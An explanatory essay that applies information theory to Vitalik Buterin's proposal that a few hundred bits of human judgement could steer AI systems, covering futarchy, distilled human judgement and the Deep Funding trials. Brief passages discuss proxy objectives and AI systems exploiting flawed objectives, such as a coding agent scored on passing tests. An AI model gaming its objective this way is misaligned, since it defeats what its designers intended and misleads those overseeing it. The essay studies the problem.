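# How many bits of human choice it takes to steer an AI system

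## What it means to count the bits in an instruction

People who direct an AI system give it information, such as a goal, a correction or a preference between two drafts. Information theory, which Claude Shannon developed in the late 1940s, measures information in bits. In February 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, suggested that people might need to supply "perhaps only a few hundred bits" and could leave the remaining work to AI. People use "bits" for several quite different quantities, so a figure like his means little until we know which one it counts.

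### Bits and choices

A bit is the information a person gains by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. Each further bit halves the possibilities that remain. MIT's lecture notes *Information, Entropy, and the Motivation for Source Codes* (2012) give the general rule that narrowing N equally likely options down to M supplies log₂(N/M) bits. Two dice can fall in 36 ways, so learning the exact roll supplies log₂ 36, or about 5.2 bits. Learning that a random decimal digit is even supplies one bit, because five of the ten digits remain.

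The same arithmetic limits what a short message can do. One yes-or-no answer separates two options, two answers separate four, and k answers separate at most 2^k. In twenty questions, a player can therefore single out any one of 2^20, or 1,048,576, objects if every question splits the remaining ones evenly by probability. UCLA's *How to write good code(s)* describes the efficient question as one that separates two equally probable outcomes, however many candidates lie on each side. Three hundred bits can pick one option out of about 2 × 10^90, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. A few hundred bits can therefore distinguish enough options, but it is harder to say where the list of options comes from.

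When the possibilities are not equally likely, an outcome of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a likely outcome carries few. In an example from MIT, a report of 75°F on a January day in Boston is far more informative than a report of 32°F. Similarly, if everyone is 99% sure that a manager will say yes, a yes carries about 0.01 bits and a no would carry 6.6. The entropy of the answer is the average of these two values, each weighted by its probability, which is 0.08 bits here.

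### Shared codebooks and description length

In April 1775 Paul Revere used about one bit to tell people across the Charles River which way the British troops were leaving Boston. The letter of 1798 that Images of Old Hawaii's *One if by Land Two if by Sea* reproduces records what he had agreed with them some days earlier: "if the British went out by Water, we would shew two Lanthorns", and one lantern if by land. The observers already knew who the British were, why the route mattered and whom to warn. The lanterns only had to select between two plans that were ready in their heads. (A dark steeple was also a signal of a kind, so the moment at which the light appeared carried some information beyond the choice of route.)

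Sender and receiver need the same list of possible messages. Monmouth University's *Lecture Notes for Telecommunications* (2004) call the mapping from signals to entries on that list a codebook. With a good codebook, a short signal can stand for a very long message. Shakespeare wrote 154 sonnets, so eight bits are enough to identify one to a reader who has the collection, as MIT points out. A reader without the collection needs the full text, which takes about 4,800 bits for roughly 600 characters at eight bits each.

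The two figures for the sonnet illustrate two measures. Description length is the number of bits in the shortest message that specifies a thing to a receiver who knows nothing about it. Conditional description length is the number of bits needed when the receiver already has certain knowledge. Mathematicians define both exactly by treating the message as a computer program. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x, and K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. The choice of programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount, so even a receiver who knows nothing about x has to know how to read the message.

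Bits of shared knowledge still count toward the total. Up to a small correction, the number of bits needed to specify x and y together equals the number needed for y plus the number needed for x given y. A reader who needs only eight bits to pick out a sonnet had to acquire the book earlier, and the book is about 740,000 bits as plain text. The codebook also limits what a short message can specify, since no eight-bit number will produce a sonnet that is missing from the collection.

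An instruction therefore has no single size in bits. *Information Theory* (Young, 2020), a set of slides for a computer security course, illustrates this with the Academy Awards. A viewer at home who thinks the five nominees equally likely learns 2.3 bits when the presenter opens the envelope, while the auditors who stuffed it learn nothing. Any claim about how many bits an AI system needs from people is incomplete unless it specifies what the system already knows.

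### What a yes reveals

Young also distinguishes the bit as a binary digit, the 0 or 1 that a machine stores, from the bit as a quantity of information. A reviewer who clicks "approve" or "reject" always produces one binary digit, but how much the click reveals about the thing under review can vary. Mutual information measures the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. In symbols, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X before seeing Y and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing Y.

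Suppose an AI system drafts plans, half of them good, and a reviewer approves or rejects each one. A reviewer who judges nine plans in ten correctly, and errs equally often on good and bad ones, cuts the uncertainty about whether each plan is good from 1 bit to 0.47. Each verdict therefore gives 0.53 bits of information about the plan, and three hundred verdicts give about 160 bits. A reviewer who approves everything gives no information about the plans, and neither does one who rejects one plan in twenty at random, even though each rejection would be a surprise and a record of the verdicts would take about 0.29 bits per plan to transmit.

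Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use mutual information to limit what any message about human preferences can accomplish. They model a designer with true preferences r\*, who encodes something about them in a message of k bits, from which the AI system constructs the objective r̂ that it will pursue. The preferences influence that objective only through the message. The objective therefore cannot hold more information about the preferences than the message does, and a message of k bits holds at most k bits:

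k ≥ I(r\*; r̂)

If the length of the message can vary with the preferences, its average length must be at least I − log₂(I + 1) − log₂ e bits, where I is the mutual information. When I is 300 bits, the subtracted terms total about ten bits. This is only a lower bound. A designer who asks a million people the same easy question can collect a million binary digits of feedback that convey very little information.

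### From letters to bits

Most instructions to AI systems are text, so it helps to know how many bits a letter carries. Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) estimated this for English. A letter drawn at random from an alphabet of 26 carries log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits. English is more predictable, so the figure falls to 4.14 bits when we account for how often each letter occurs, 3.56 with pairs of letters, and about 3.3 with triples.

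To capture the effect of longer stretches of text, Shannon had a person guess passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, one character at a time. When the guesser could see the 100 preceding characters, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100. From the full record of guesses, Shannon calculated that such a character carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits, and he put ordinary literary English at "something of the order of one bit per letter". He acknowledged that the samples were small and that he had proved the lower limit only for a perfect guesser.

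Shannon used a thought experiment to explain why guesses measure information. He took a passage of 129 characters, of which a subject had guessed 89 correctly, and replaced each correctly guessed character with a dash. An "identical twin" of the subject, who would make exactly the same guesses, could restore the whole passage from the dashes and the remaining 40 letters. The twins' shared knowledge of English serves as a very large codebook.

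Large language models learn by playing much the same game, and researchers have recently used them as the guessers. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports that four models' estimates of bits per character were within Shannon's limits at 100 characters of context and kept declining slowly out to about 10,000. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) covers models of up to 70 billion parameters and much longer stretches of books and scientific papers. The number of bits per character still declined with every doubling of the context, with no sign of levelling off. One bit per letter is thus a round figure for an ordinary passage, and a sentence late in a long document carries fewer bits per letter for a reader who knows the preceding text.

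The round figure of one bit per character is good enough for sizing an instruction. English words average 4.5 letters, or 5.5 characters with the space, so 300 bits correspond to about 55 words, or a short paragraph. Shannon's two limits give a range of 40 to 90 words. Poetry is harder to predict than prose, so the sonnet would take something over 600 bits, which exceeds the 300-bit allowance.

The length of a text in bits is an upper limit on how much it conveys about its author's wishes. A 300-bit paragraph may convey far fewer bits about them, because some of its bits reflect only the choice between "begin" and "start", politeness or the order of clauses.

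### Objectives and proxies

An objective function is a rule for scoring outcomes or decisions, and an AI system tries to make the score as high as it can. A chess program might score a win as 1 and a loss as 0. People seldom have such a rule for what they want in ordinary life. A Gresham College (2023) talk gives the example of sending someone for coffee, where common sense lets a person weigh considerations against each other in ways that are extremely difficult to write into instructions. It also cites King Midas, who wanted to be rich and wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. He got his wish and could no longer eat or drink.

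Midas's wish was a proxy objective, which is the objective a system receives and only approximates what people want. Marklund and colleagues write r\* for the true reward function and r̂ for the proxy. In a common method they describe, designers show people pairs of partial histories of a system's behaviour, record which of each pair people choose, train a neural network to predict those choices, and derive the proxy from the network. Designers can also write a proxy by hand, for example by scoring a coding agent on the number of software tests its code passes.

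The mutual information between r\* and r̂ then measures how much of what people want has reached the objective. The count starts from a probability distribution over the preferences the designer might have, and the designer needs no bits to specify whatever that distribution already settles. For example, if everyone who could be ordering coffee would want the kitchen to remain standing, the order need not mention it, though the system still has to use that knowledge when it acts.

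### Three quantities and three jobs

These definitions separate two quantities that writers on the subject often confuse. The description length of human values is the size of a message that would specify them to a receiver with no knowledge of people. The conditional description length is the size of the message needed when the receiver already knows a great deal about people. For the sonnet, that change of receiver reduced the message from thousands of bits to eight. Someone who answers a claim about a few hundred bits by pointing to the complexity of human values has usually switched from the conditional count to the full one. To support the objection, they also need to argue that the receiver lacks the relevant knowledge, or has it and will not use it.

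A rate also involves time. Young measures the content of a message in bits and the capacity of a channel in bits per second. A person who answers one considered yes-or-no question a minute supplies at most 60 bits an hour. A 300-bit message therefore takes that person at least five hours, which is very little if people send it once. If the system needs a new 300 bits every hour, supplying them takes five such people working without a break, and more if their answers are sometimes wrong.

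Bits can also serve different purposes. One is to choose among submissions that AI systems have already produced. Picking the best of 1,000 takes ten bits, or at least nineteen verdicts from the careful reviewer described above, at 0.53 bits each. That is little human input, but the result can be no better than the best submission.

Describing a single task to an AI system usually takes perhaps a paragraph, and the system has to fill in what the paragraph omits. The first message doesn't have to be complete, because the person can check the result and send a correction. Marklund and colleagues observe that most known cases of a system exploiting a flawed objective were benign, and that designers can typically fix the objective afterwards.

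If an AI system's values are fixed permanently, people can't correct them with later instructions. The original message, or knowledge that the system both has and applies, must already cover what people would want in situations nobody foresaw. Ten bits can pick the winner of a contest with a thousand entries. They can also pick one of 1,024 value systems, but only if someone has already drawn up the list.

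## The steering wheel proposal and its estimate of a few hundred bits

Buterin's figure comes from his essay *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*, published on 28 February 2025. It deals with how groups make decisions, including governments, workplaces and DAOs (decentralised autonomous organisations, which keep their rules and money on a blockchain and whose members usually vote on how to spend the money). In Buterin's scheme, people supply a small number of carefully considered judgements. AI systems treat those judgements as an objective function and make a very large number of decisions that fit them as closely as possible.

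### Why Buterin rejects both mass voting and a single AI

Democratic structures spread power and stop one person from changing a group's direction on a whim, but they give voters little reason to think hard. *An Introduction to Futarchy* (Buterin, 2014) cites an estimate that a single vote has a one in ten million chance of having an effect in a United States national election. An attacker needs few votes to win when few members take part, and an influential figure governs in practice if most members copy that person's vote.

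A group could instead hand the work to one AI system. The members would write their wishes into a text file, put the file into the model's standing instructions, and give the model internet access and the keys to the group's money and accounts. Buterin expects many groups to do this and thinks the result will be good enough for many purposes. He objects to using this approach for institutions that have to last, because people with opposed interests must be able to trust them for years.

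Buterin's standard for such institutions is credible neutrality, which he explained in a 2020 post for the online journal Nakamoto. A mechanism is credibly neutral if people can easily see from its design that it does not favour or disfavour anyone in particular. "Anyone who mines a block gets 2 ETH" (Ethereum's currency) passes this test, while a rule that gives Bob 1,000 coins for his good work fails it. Buterin lists four rules for building such a mechanism: keep specific people and outcomes out of it, make its code and operation publicly checkable, keep it simple, and change it rarely. Simplicity matters because a designer who can adjust fifty interacting parameters can probably find settings that produce whatever outcome he wants, which is much harder with one or two. Frequent changes are a risk because each one lets the designer use current knowledge of his friends' circumstances to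 favour them.

Buterin gives a language model zero out of four. Training leaves it with preferences about people and outcomes that nobody wrote down, and he cites research suggesting that major models valued lives in Pakistan far more highly than lives in the United States. Developers can publish a model's parameters, but readers still cannot tell from them what the model prefers. He estimates that the shortest description of a language model would take tens of billions of bits, about as much as all American federal, state and local law. Finally, AI changes so quickly that the group would have to replace its model about every three months, and whoever chose the replacement would hold the real power.

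Buterin therefore proposes a simple mechanism as the rules of the game, with AI systems as the players. Markets already work this way, since property law is fairly simple and most of the intelligence comes from the people who trade. The players can be language models, people using AI tools, or anything else, and they can change every few months while the rules stay the same. He describes two mechanisms of this type, futarchy and distilled human judgement.

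### Futarchy

In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson sums up his proposed form of government as "vote values, but bet beliefs". Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare that officials can calculate afterward. Speculators bet on how each proposed policy would affect that measure, and a proposal becomes law when the betting clearly indicates it would raise expected welfare.

Buterin gives an example of how the bets work. Suppose the measure is GDP ten years from now, in trillions of dollars, and the proposal is to bail out the banks. One market trades a token that pays a dollar per trillion of GDP if the bailout happens, and a second market trades a token that pays the same if it does not. Over two weeks the first token's price averages $24.94 and the second's $26.20, so the government does not bail out the banks. The organisers reverse all trades in the first market,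 and ten years later they pay the holders of the second token according to actual GDP.

In the 2025 essay, Buterin sets up the bets slightly differently. People bet on whether the group will choose yes or no, on the value of the measure M if it chooses yes (and zero otherwise), and on the value of M if it chooses no (and zero otherwise). If traders put the chance of a yes at 40%, the GDP forecasts above would give prices of about $9.98 and $15.72 for the last two bets. Dividing each price by the probability of the matching choice recovers $24.94 and $26.20.

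In futarchy, people mainly contribute by choosing M, which takes few bits. Choosing five measures from a list of 1,000 takes about 43 bits, and giving each one of ten possible weights takes another 17, or about 60 in total. People must also define the measures, record their values later and repair M when someone finds a way to game it.

Hanson and Buterin differ on how much such a short message can capture. Hanson thinks rich and satisfied nations are not very hard to tell from poor and miserable ones after the fact. GDP may therefore be good enough, and legislators could add happiness, inequality, health, leisure and the environment. Buterin collected objections in 2014, including that people may disagree about the measure as much as they now disagree about policies. A lobbyist could also try to add something to the measure that rises whenever a favoured policy passes. The lobbying problem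 grows as the objective gets shorter, because each part then affects more decisions.

Another objection is that small effects are hard to trade on. In Buterin's example, an analyst expects a company's share price to be $7.20 in a year, give or take $2.50, and thinks that the chief executive adds $0.08 to it. Market prices imply that she adds $0.30. The analyst has good reason to bet against that figure, but would also have to bet on the whole share price, whose uncertainty is about thirty times the $0.08 effect. Buterin concluded that futarchy would probably work well for large decisions and much less well for small ones.

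By November 2024 Buterin was more hopeful about small decisions. Skilled traders will not spend hours on a market where they can make only a few hundred dollars, but *From prediction markets to info finance* argues that AI traders could supply fairly good information even in a market with $10 of trading. Even with cheaper analysis, it would still be hard to bet on a small effect without also betting on everything else that affects the outcome.

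### Distilled human judgement

Futarchy requires something that people can measure later. No later measurement will show how much credit each of several thousand programmers deserves for a project, or whether a comment broke a forum's rules. For such questions Buterin proposes distilled human judgement, in which a jury answers a small sample and the AI submissions that best match its answers decide all the rest. It has four steps:

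1. The organisers draw up a very long list of questions, perhaps a million.
2. A jury answers a small sample of them, perhaps 100, and puts a lot of effort into each. The organisers can phrase the questions indirectly. "Does Alice or Bob deserve more credit, and how many times more?" is easier to answer than "What percentage of the credit does Alice deserve?"
3. Anyone may submit a list of answers to all the questions, produced by AI or in any other way.
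4. The organisers compare the submitted lists with the jury's answers, and the combination of lists that fits them best supplies the final answer to every question.

An earlier version used traders instead of submitted lists. Buterin credits Hanson with the idea of opening a small market on every question, where people bet on what a slow, trusted group of judges would decide. The judges would hear only about 0.01% of the cases, or 100 in a million, and the organisers might reverse the trades in the rest. A trader who would make $10 on a case that reaches the judges then expects to make a tenth of a cent on an average case, so the scheme suits participants who can produce answers for almost nothing.

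The sample must also be a good guide to the questions the jury never sees. Buterin notes that expert jurors give better answers on subjects they choose themselves, but they may then favour people they know or leave whole areas unrated. He also expects contributors to produce large amounts of impressive-looking, useless code to fool AI judges. As a remedy, he suggests letting anyone flag an item, which guarantees that the jury will examine it. The person who flagged it earns a reward if the jury agrees and pays a penalty if it does not.

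### Scoring the submissions

In the rule that Buterin gives for credit questions, each jury answer concerns two candidates, A and B, and a ratio r, which is how many times more credit B deserves than A. A submitted list x gives them the shares x_A and x_B. Its score is the sum over all the jury's answers of

(log x_B − log x_A − log r)²

and the lowest score is best. The expression in brackets is zero when the list has exactly the ratio the juror gave. Because the rule uses logarithms, a ratio twice as large as the juror's costs the same as a ratio half as large. Because it squares the difference, a ratio that is wrong by a factor of four costs four times as much as one that is wrong by a factor of two.

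Suppose a juror says Bob deserves four times as much credit as Alice. One list gives Alice 10% and Bob 20%, a ratio of two. Another gives Alice 5% and Bob 40%, a ratio of eight. With logarithms to base 2, each list has a penalty of 1. An equal mixture gives Alice 7.5% and Bob 30%, exactly the juror's ratio, so its penalty is zero.

Buterin therefore looks for the best mixture of lists, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. He published a toy program in which the user acts as the jury and divides the credit for defeating Sauron in *The Lord of the Rings*. In his run, the best mixture was 0.199 times Claude's list plus 0.801 times DeepSeek's, and it fitted the jury's answers better than any single list.

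The same weights would divide the prize money among the submitters. Entering the same list twice gains nothing, because the two copies share the weight that one would have received. A list's weight depends on the other lists as well as its own quality, so a mediocre list whose errors offset the leader's can earn a share, and a good list that closely resembles a slightly better one can earn nothing.

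Squared penalties also let one extreme answer from a juror strongly affect the result. The rule seems to have changed for this or a similar reason during trials of the mechanism, which Ethereum's developers call Deep Funding. One entrant's post in the forum thread *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* describes a squared error on log-ratios, as in Buterin's essay. A post by an entrant in a later round, in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, describes Huber loss, which grows with the square of a small error but only in proportion to a large one.

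### Counting the bits in the jury's answers

Buterin's example of 100 jury answers leads to a number similar to his estimate of a few hundred bits, which he does not derive. In each answer, a juror judges which of two candidates deserves more and by how much. The first judgment is worth one bit if both candidates are equally likely to deserve more. For the second, suppose the juror in effect chooses among four equally likely ranges, such as under 1.5 times, 1.5 to 3 times, 3 to 10 times, and over 10 times. That choice is worth two bits, which makes three bits per answer, so 100 answers carry at most 300 bits.

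The real amount is lower, partly because the answers overlap. If Bob deserves twice as much as Alice and Carol three times as much as Bob, a third answer comparing Carol with Alice adds little. Jurors also make mistakes. If the true log-ratios and the jurors' errors are both normally distributed, with variances S and E, each answer carries ½ log₂(1 + S/E) bits about the true ratio. For example, if the true ratios typically differ from one by a factor of four and jurors are typically wrong by a factor of two, S/E is 4, so each answer carries about 1.2 bits and 100 answers carry about 116. To supply three bits per answer, a juror would typically have to be within about 19% of the true ratio.

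The count also leaves out human input other than answers. People decide that defeating Sauron is the right goal, write the question and list the candidates for credit. If jurors choose which questions to answer, their choice could also carry a lot of information, since picking 100 questions out of a million takes about 1,470 bits. If the questions are chosen at random instead, the choice carries no information about anyone's preferences.

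### How many answers it takes to rank the submissions

Ten bits are enough to pick one submission out of 1,000 only if the jury already knows which is best. It doesn't, so it has to answer some of the questions itself and see how often each list agrees with its answers. For simplicity, each answer on a list counts as right or wrong according to its direction only. A list's error rate is then the share of all the questions on which it disagrees with the answer the jury would have given.

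Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how misleading a random sample can be. If the jury answers n randomly chosen questions, the chance that a list's error rate in the sample differs from its true error rate by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). With N lists, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most N times as large. Setting that chance equal to δ and solving for n gives

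n = ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

For 1,000 lists, an accuracy of 0.1 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the numerator is about 10.6 and the denominator is 0.02, which gives about 530 answers. Other values behave quite differently depending on which quantity changes:

| Submitted lists | Accuracy of each error rate | Jury answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | within 0.23 | 100 |
| 1,000 | within 0.1 | 530 |
| 1,000 | within 0.05 | 2,120 |
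| 1,000,000 | within 0.1 | 876 |

Increasing the number of submissions a thousandfold requires only about 350 more answers, while halving the error requires four times as many answers. The formula does not depend on the number of questions, so the same 530 answers would be enough for a billion questions. This is the strongest argument for Buterin's idea that a small amount of human judgement can govern a large number of decisions. If each answer takes an hour, 50 jurors could give 530 answers in about eleven hours each.

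An accuracy of 0.1 is still fairly coarse. One list may look 0.1 better than it is while the best list looks 0.1 worse, so the winner's error rate could be up to 20 percentage points higher than the best list's. With 100 answers, the gap could reach 46 points. These are worst-case limits, and a real contest will usually do better. If one of the 1,000 lists matches the jury on every question, 94 answers are enough to eliminate, with 95% confidence, every list whose error rate is above 10%. Buterin's 100 answers would suffice in that case, but no list can match every answer if jurors disagree.

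The calculation depends on random sampling. If the organisers let jurors choose their questions, or if flagged items make up much of the sample, the error rate in the sample no longer estimates the error rate on the whole list. The organisers could correct for this by recording how likely each question was to reach the jury and weighting the answers accordingly.

The formula also assumes that the submitters fixed their lists before they learned anything about the jury's answers. If the organisers publish exact scores and accept revisions, an entrant can change one answer at a time, watch the score, and work out the jury's answer to every question in the sample. The resulting list would match the jury on all 530 of those questions but might be worthless on the remaining 999,470. Mixing lists raises a milder form of the same problem, because the organisers choose the mixture after seeing the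 answers. If they consider every pair of lists, with weights in whole percentages, there are about 49 million candidates and the formula gives about 1,070 answers.

A jury can make up for random errors by giving more answers. If each juror gives the wrong direction at random one time in ten, the differences between lists shrink by a fifth and the jury needs about 830 answers instead of 530. Extra answers do not help when the jurors share a bias, because the list that best reproduces the bias will win. This has already happened in a mild form in the Deep Funding trials. According to *Lessons from Building Verdict*, the typical juror said that one project was worth five times another, while the ratios that best reconciled all the answers were typically only 1.8.

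### Where the content of the answer comes from

With a million questions and perhaps ten bits for each number, a submitted list contains about ten million bits. The jury's 300 bits are 0.003% of that. The jury had even less effect on the final list in the Sauron example. Once the lists were fixed and only two of them mattered, the jury determined only a single weight, 0.199, which takes about ten bits to write to three decimal places.

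The submitters therefore write the submissions, and the jury selects and weights them. A mixture of lists can't give a candidate a share above the highest or below the lowest in those lists. If every submission gives Carol between 1% and 3% of the credit, the final answer will too, even if every juror thinks she deserves 10%. Futarchy has a similar limit, since traders can bet only on policies that somebody has proposed.

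Buterin guards against this by letting anyone enter, so a person who sees that the existing lists undervalue Carol can submit a better one and collect a share of the prize. Jurors can also influence the lists without sending any bits during the contest, because submitters try to predict what careful jurors would say and adjust their models accordingly. Open entry helps only if some submitters know something that the others have missed. If most of them start from the same few language models, they are likely to share many biases, and a jury can remove a bias only if at least one list is free of it.

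This fits awkwardly with the principle that led Buterin to reject a single AI. In his post for Nakamoto he wrote that "most bits of information in the output should come from the participants' inputs", rather than from rules inside the mechanism. Distilled human judgement satisfies this if the AI submitters count as participants, but the people affected by the decisions supply only a tiny fraction of the bits. Buterin answers that these bits matter more than their number suggests, because checking a proposed answer is often easier than producing one, as with a sudoku. How far that holds for the work AI systems now do is a separate question.

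Buterin also sees an advantage in how indirectly the jurors affect the results. A corrupt committee can vote to pay a particular company, but a bribed juror changes only one answer out of 100, which slightly shifts the weights on lists that cover a million questions. He compares this to the rule of law, where legislators pass general rules and other officials apply them to particular cases. The protection is weaker when the companies that submit lists also stand to gain from the result, because they influence individual payments much more directly than a juror does.

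### The decisions the estimate applies to

Buterin's examples are all decisions that an institution might have to make in large numbers. They include assigning credit, enforcing a forum's rules, and judging which Ethereum addresses belong to real and distinct people or which physical objects improve the look of their surroundings. In each case the organisers have already chosen the question, the candidates and the form of the answer. Buterin does not claim that a few hundred bits could tell an AI system everything people value, and elsewhere he has called for AI tools that take in more human input.

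The limited scope also limits the damage a poor objective can do. Buterin pointed out in 2014 that if an unrestrained government used GDP per capita as its only measure, the winning policy could be to kill everyone except the very rich. He thought futarchy much safer for a DAO that used it only to decide who received each round's new tokens, because at worst one round's tokens would go to someone who squandered them.

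## The Deep Funding trials

Deep Funding uses distilled human judgement for a similarly limited purpose, dividing donations among the open-source programs that Ethereum depends on. These programs are free, so no market price shows what each one is worth.

### A graph with 15,000 weights

The organisers drew a graph with Ethereum at the top. Below it are core projects, such as the programs that run the network and the languages people use to write software for it. Below those are the libraries that each core project uses. Every link has a weight, which is the share of the upper item's credit due to the lower one. Deep Funding's *Scaling High Quality Human Judgement* set a goal of 15,000 weights. *Deep Funding*, by Gitcoin, which runs grant rounds for open-source software, described a contest over 5,000 code repositories, with a leaderboard that ranked entries by how well they matched 500 jury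 answers. For each answer, a juror said which of two projects mattered more and by how many times. The organisers offered entrants $30,000 in prizes, and another $20,000 to people who improved the contest's design.

Each core project also has an originality score, the share of credit it keeps for its own work. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, in *Deep Funding*, suggest 0.2 for the Brave browser, which builds on Google's Chromium, and 0.8 for the programming language Solidity, which aims to rely on little else. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* shows how the weights turn into payments. In a $350,000 round, a project with a weight of 0.1 and an originality score of 0.8 would keep $28,000, and the libraries it uses would share $7,000.

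Allan Niemerg, who later rebuilt the jurors' software, reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that, at the lowest level of the graph, the early tool showed project maintainers long lists that mixed essential libraries with build tools and text formatters. He writes that these comparisons largely failed because weighing a critical library against a formatter is not a meaningful judgement. The trial the organisers completed in late 2025 covered only 45 core projects, not their dependencies.

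### What the jurors supplied

Niemerg counts about 650 comparisons from 45 jurors over roughly nine months, or about 17 a week for the whole jury. The organisers report 700 and published 628 of them. They used 407 for training and the public leaderboard, and held back the others to decide the final ranking.

David Gasquez, a data scientist who entered the contest, analysed the 407 answers in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*. They covered 321 of about 1,080 possible pairs of projects, and 252 of those pairs had only one juror each. The median juror answered 12 questions, and the six busiest gave 28% of the answers. When two or more jurors judged the same pair, they all agreed 58% of the time.

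Niemerg reports a similar figure, with jurors disagreeing 40% of the time about which project should rank higher. That rate gives a rough estimate of how much information each answer carried. Suppose that all the jurors are trying to report the same ranking, and that each gets the direction wrong independently with the same probability. Two jurors disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so a 40% disagreement rate means each is right about 72% of the time (2 × 0.72 × 0.28 ≈ 0.40). Each answer then carries about 0.15 bits about the shared ranking, so 650 answers carry at most about 100 bits. If some pairs are easy and others close to a coin toss, the same disagreement rate allows up to 0.2 bits per answer, or 130 bits in total.

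This estimate treats every disagreement as an error. Niemerg thinks some of the disagreement came from real differences over what Ethereum should value, and some came from the difficulty of an unfamiliar task. Where jurors really differ, each juror's answers may accurately describe that juror's views, but there is no single ranking for an AI system to match.

Jurors were less reliable at judging how much more valuable one project was than another than at judging which was more valuable. Gasquez found no juror who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. He did find jurors who rated A three times as valuable as B and B twice as valuable as C, but A only twice as valuable as C, where consistency would require six times. A few extreme answers had a large effect. Removing one juror's 17 answers, out of 407, changed the projects' weights by 34% on average, while removing any other juror's changed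 them by less than 6%. Another answer rated Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing Solidity programs. Once Niemerg reconciled it with the other answers, Solidity received about a quarter of all the money. The software never showed jurors this result, so nobody knows whether that juror wanted it.

The formula that turns comparisons into weights had a similar influence. The prediction market that ran beside the contest used Huber loss, which limits the effect of extreme answers, while the contest kept squared errors. According to Gasquez's notes, *Deep Funding*, Huber loss gave the repository of Ethereum's proposed technical standards 30% of the weight, which jurors did not consider reasonable. The choice of formula therefore affects how a great deal of money is distributed, and a count of the jury's bits does not include that choice.

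### Thirty entries and a prediction market

The contest on the 45 projects drew 30 entries, and the organisers used the winner's weights to divide the funds. Gasquez's entry got most of its information from language models. He gave nine of them web search tools, had them compare the projects in pairs, and fitted weights to their 612 answers with the contest's formula. These weights held first place on the public leaderboard for most of the contest without using any jury data. Adding the jurors' answers did not improve the score.

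That result fits Buterin's expectation that AI systems can do most of the work, but it also means that the jury had little visible effect on a leading entry. Gasquez later found that an entrant could have placed in the top three with an even simpler method, which ignored the projects and adjusted 45 numbers to fit the published comparisons as closely as possible. He adds that this "doesn't generalize at all", since it provides no information about a project that no juror has compared.

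The organisers ran a prediction market on the same jury answers. For each project, traders could buy a token that would pay out the weight the jury eventually gave that project. Yeung and colleagues preferred this to a contest because contest entrants can submit many variations and collect a prize for whichever happens to fit, whereas in a market each variation costs money. Their other reasons were that traders can limit their bets to projects they know, and that a jury could check only a few markets chosen at random, as in the scheme that Buterin credits to Hanson.

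They also argue that a market could be more accurate than its own jury. A trader who knew the jurors' biases would bet on the biased answer. If the organisers keep the jurors' identities secret, traders cannot predict the biases, so their best bet is the project's true value. This argument weakens once a round's comparisons become public, because traders can then study how its jurors tended to err, as several entrants in the next contest did.

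Traders bet more than $10,000 on their predictions. Of the ten model builders who received a subsidy to trade, five made a profit and three made a small loss. The organisers had supplied about $44,000 so that traders would always find someone to trade with, and got back about $38,000. They regard the $6,000 loss as the price of the information. The amount they supplied also affected the result, because prices move less in a market with more money in it.

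### New tools for jurors

Gitcoin's 24th grant round, GG24, set aside $350,000 for Deep Funding and 98 projects. The winning AI model from the first trial picked 80 of 201 candidates. The organisers removed the picks that broke the round's rules and added 44 projects from the earlier trial. They also added Deep Funding's own repository by hand, which is hard to reconcile with Buterin's rule against writing particular beneficiaries into a mechanism. The winning model also supplied the market's opening prices.

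Niemerg built a new voting tool, Verdict, between October and December 2025. It let jurors skip questions and gave them a short AI-written description of each project, the feature they praised most. The organisers asked each juror for ten comparisons and three judgements of originality, and expected each answer to take between 2 and 20 minutes. In total, that is between about half an hour and more than four hours of unpaid work.

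Few people took part. Buterin shared the announcement and it brought many visitors, but after about three months Verdict had about 50 logins, and about 20 jurors had finished. Most answers came from people contacted personally by Devansh Mehta, who ran the round. Almost all the judgements about dependencies came from his meetings or calls with maintainers. Niemerg concluded that motivation was the main constraint, and proposed withholding money from each project until someone connected with it had completed the questions. This would produce more answers from people who know the projects well, but they would have a financial interest in the result.

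Verdict also showed jurors an AI recommendation for every comparison, with a winner, a multiple and a reason. Niemerg derived the recommendations from weights that Gasquez had published, and instructed the language model to depart from them less than 10% of the time. He also gave the model each project's rank in those weights when it wrote the descriptions. Jurors therefore read material that already reflected the opinion of Gasquez, a contestant whose later entries would be scored partly on the jury's answers. A juror who accepts a recommendation after thinking about it still supplies information, but one who accepts it to save time supplies almost none, and their recorded answers are the same.

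For dependencies, Verdict replaced paired comparisons with a full list of weights that an AI system had filled in. An AI agent first cut 13,099 possible links between projects and libraries to 5,314, at a cost of $10 to $15. Maintainers then corrected the entries they thought were wrong, perhaps four to seven out of 70. Several said that the AI system had correctly identified the three to five most important libraries in nearly every case. Maintainers also knew things that the system didn't. For example, one raised a library's weight because of its role in upcoming work on Ethereum.

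### How the leaderboard stopped measuring quality

The GG24 contest ran from March to May 2026. In its hardest part, entrants submitted 3,677 weights to divide the credit for each of 83 projects among its dependencies. An entry's score was the sum of the absolute differences between its weights and the jury's for each project, averaged over the projects. Half of the score is the average share of credit that the entry gave to the wrong libraries. An even split among all the libraries scored 1.54, so it misplaced 77% of the credit.

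Entrants could submit three times a day, and they could work out the true weights from an exact score of this kind. Suppose an entrant assigns all of a project's credit to one library, then moves half of it to a second library whose true share is 0.11. If the first library's true share is below a half, its error falls by 0.5. The second library's error rises from 0.11 to 0.39, so the total error falls by 0.22, exactly twice that library's true share. One submission per library is therefore enough in principle. The public leaderboard used only 162 of the 3,677 weights, from three projects, so an entrant could recover all 162 in about eight weeks.

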